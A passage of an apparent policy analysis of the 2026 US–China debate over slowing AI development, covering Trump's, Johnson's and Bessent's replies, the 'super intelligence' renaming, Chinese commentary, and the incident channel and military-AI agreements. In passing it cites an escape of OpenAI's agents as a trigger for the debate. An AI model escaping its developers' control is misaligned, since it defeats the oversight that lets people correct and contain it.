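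House Speaker Mike Johnson replied on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays his remarks from Reuters. Johnson rejected something stricter than Amodei had proposed. He also ignored the part of the plan that doesn't depend on China, which would ease the pressure that American companies put on each other.

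Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that America had to stay ahead of China. His position allowed for more regulation than Johnson's, since a government can hold a company responsible for accidents without telling it how fast to work.

Trump refused most emphatically, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. In a series of posts that week, which Leavy's column praises, he declared that whoever wins AI wins. On 21 September he assured the public that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The conservative site RedState welcomed the speech as a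 rejection of "globalist" control over AI (Clark, 2026, *Trump*).

| September reply | Frame | Restraint accepted | Restraint refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | A competition with China, with no claim that the winner would dominate for good | Whatever companies impose on themselves | A moratorium |
| Bessent | A race with China that also creates shared dangers | Accountability for laboratories, and alerts about incidents | Anything that gives up the American lead |
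| Trump | The advantage frame: whoever wins AI wins | Alerts about incidents | A slowdown, and new guardrails that might threaten American leadership |

Trump and Amodei both think it would be terrible for China to win, so the advantage frame alone does not explain why they disagreed. They differ over how dangerous AI is. Trump sees an enormous prize and almost no risk of catastrophe, and in the formal models that combination makes the strongest case for racing. Amodei sees a similar prize but a serious risk of losing control.

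### "Super intelligence" as an official term

Trump also told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the old term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as the start of an era. In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but the order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

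On 6 November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted to expand it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Trump uses the term for all AI, including the chatbots that people already use, so he was not specifically endorsing machines far more capable than humans.

Trump has also said "superior intelligence". Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, sees this as a sign that he is adopting the technologists' idea of AI as a mind that may surpass humans, and no longer just a tool. But Trump explained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", so he may only want a more impressive name. Neither his estimate of the danger nor his policy visibly changed when he began using the new term.

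The new name could still make it harder to discuss banning only superintelligence. Some people would support such a ban but welcome AI in hospitals and factories. If official documents use the same term for both, a proposal to ban superintelligence looks like a proposal to ban AI.

### How Chinese experts and officials interpreted the debate

Experts quoted in Global Times on 16 September said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said that officials wanted to preserve American technological hegemony and that companies called for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast. Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, and said that they all "want others to slow down while they keep running."

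Li Yong, who studies international trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a story that protects investors' interests. Li saw them as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking. Zhou said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

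The experts were right that Amodei wanted to restrict China, since he openly asked for that. That does not show he was pretending to fear AI, because someone who feared both a Chinese lead and losing control of AI would write much the same essay. A state newspaper chose the three experts, none of whom specialises in AI safety, so their remarks are better evidence of how state media wanted readers to see the debate than of what Chinese AI scientists thought.

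Ma's prediction is harder to dismiss. The companies promised access for evaluators, but neither Amodei's essay nor Altman's posts set a schedule for slowing down. METR later found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. But most of the period METR studied came before the essay, so the finding can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

The official Chinese response was more guarded. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the proposed slowdown, neither accepted nor rejected it. He said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, and warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Visiting Washington later that month, Xi Jinping repeated that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).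 Two months later the *Qiushi* essay warned of a threat to human survival, but it also did not propose a slowdown.

In the moratorium model, the country that is behind is less willing to pause. Amodei's plan gave Beijing another reason to hesitate, because it called for China to slow down and would also have made it harder for China to catch up.

### What the two governments agreed

The two governments did agree to talk and to warn each other. In New York the weekend before Xi's visit, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security, according to Prompt Guy's newsletter *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* also reports that economic officials discussed early warnings in New York.

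After the summit of 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for communicating about incidents (IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes as light on details. The two countries also promised an agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces.

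Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described a somewhat larger programme on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

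Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into exactly what the word meant. They cannot yet agree on a limit for chatbots or for machines that could outthink humanity, because they have not settled which of the two they are discussing.

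The clearest limit concerned war. Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations. The second wording is much narrower, since it would not rule out a drone choosing its own target in a small clash. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who has three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation and may not control the decision.

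Bessent said this agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview urged American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He could support both because the agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves laboratories free to make it as capable as they can. Similarly, the American practitioners in IST's survey overwhelmingly wanted humans to decide on nuclear weapons, but only a third put safety before speed.

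| Measure | What it asks of each country | Does it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warning the other side about serious accidents | No |
| SI Dialogue | Discussing risks and benefits, and comparing ways of testing models | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Keeping AI from launching major operations alone | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Unclear | Not on the terms made public |

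The incident channel could still make stricter limits easier later. A government that learns of real failures in the other country has reason to think the danger is greater, and one that receives honest warnings has some reason to trust its rival. But the channel depends on each country reporting its own accidents. A laboratory that fears for its reputation, or a government that fears revealing a new capability, may decide that an incident is not serious enough to report.

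The US Commerce Department meanwhile tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The new limits include chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

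By late November Washington had moved towards the tighter controls in Amodei's plan, which restrain China, but had not adopted its restraints on American companies. This makes the interpretation in Global Times look more plausible than it did from his essay alone. It doesn't show that the essay caused the new controls, because the House had already passed a bill on foreign data centres in January.

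### Whether people changed their frame, their estimate of risk or their policy

Amodei changed his position most clearly. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies held back. In June he called for collective action and warned that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far off. By September he wanted to slow down.

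He described AI much as before, as a source of cures and growth that would be dangerous in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China". But he now expected the danger sooner, because AI was advancing faster than the work to make it safe. His case fits the idea that someone can still see AI as a strategic advantage while becoming more willing to restrain it as the perceived risk rises.

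Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, restraint can mean accepting a slower pace in return for a lower risk, without giving up the technology. This is closer to the formal model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose how much safety to give up for speed.

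OpenAI's change was at least as striking. In March 2025 it told the White House that state AI rules might undermine national security, and it repeatedly cited China when asking for favourable policies. Eighteen months later it supported state safety laws, and Altman said competition could not justify recklessness. The company may have become more worried, or it may have decided after its agents escaped that it could no longer oppose safety rules. Musk said he had long been sounding the alarm, so his support for the essay is weak evidence of any change.

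In Washington, the arguments stayed nearly the same. Trump refused to sign the May order because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, and he gave almost the same reason for resisting guardrails in September. He has accepted an incident channel and a limit on military AI, but this small change of policy does not require him to describe AI differently or consider it more dangerous. Bessent has given shared dangers more attention than Trump has. He described the talks as a way to combine competition with responsibility, adding an argument for cooperation without giving up the race argument.

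Xi's language about human control and the Chinese foreign ministry's call for open development both repeated earlier statements. China accepted the dialogue and the channel, which suit its view that major countries should manage AI together. None of this shows whether its leaders now fear AI more than they did in the summer.

### Other explanations for the episode

The summer incidents explain the timing better than they explain who took which side. The staff statement came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but Anthropic had asked for a way to pause seven weeks before the disclosure. People drew opposite conclusions from public reports of the same escape. Amodei saw a reason to slow down, while Johnson still thought that companies could regulate themselves.

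Company interests may have shaped those conclusions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI development speeds up, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move safely. Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to letting a handful of organisations control it.

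Company interests alone do not explain everyone's position. Meta's chief scientist signed the staff statement on the same day that Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", though a scientist and a chief executive may have different things to lose. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already asking for tighter export controls in July. Because it was requesting these controls openly, it did not invent the slowdown as an excuse for them.

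Antitrust law gave the companies another reason to involve the government, since competitors who agree to limit their products may be breaking it. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

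The legal risk makes public calls for a slowdown harder to interpret. An executive may sincerely want an agreement but be legally unable to make one, or may call for one knowing that the law makes it unlikely. The legal risk does not explain the refusals in Washington, because an administration that wanted the companies to slow down together could have offered them legal protection or supported a law that bound them all.

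The November elections explain little of Trump's position. Polls had found majorities for stricter AI rules, so a president following voters on this issue would have softened his stance before the vote. Instead, Trump mocked the warnings in September and made his "100 percent" statement three days after midterm elections that went badly for him. Fear of losing the industry's campaign money would explain his conduct better, but no direct evidence shows that it influenced him.

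The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models probably affected both sides of the American debate. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Qi cites Stanford University's finding that the overall performance gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to 2.7%. Ma says the shrinking gap is why American companies wanted everyone else to slow down.

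In the moratorium model, by contrast, a narrowing gap makes the leader less willing to accept a mutual pause, which fits Johnson's refusal better than Amodei's proposal. It also makes the country behind more willing, so China should become more willing to pause as it catches up. American chip controls are meant to stop China from catching up.
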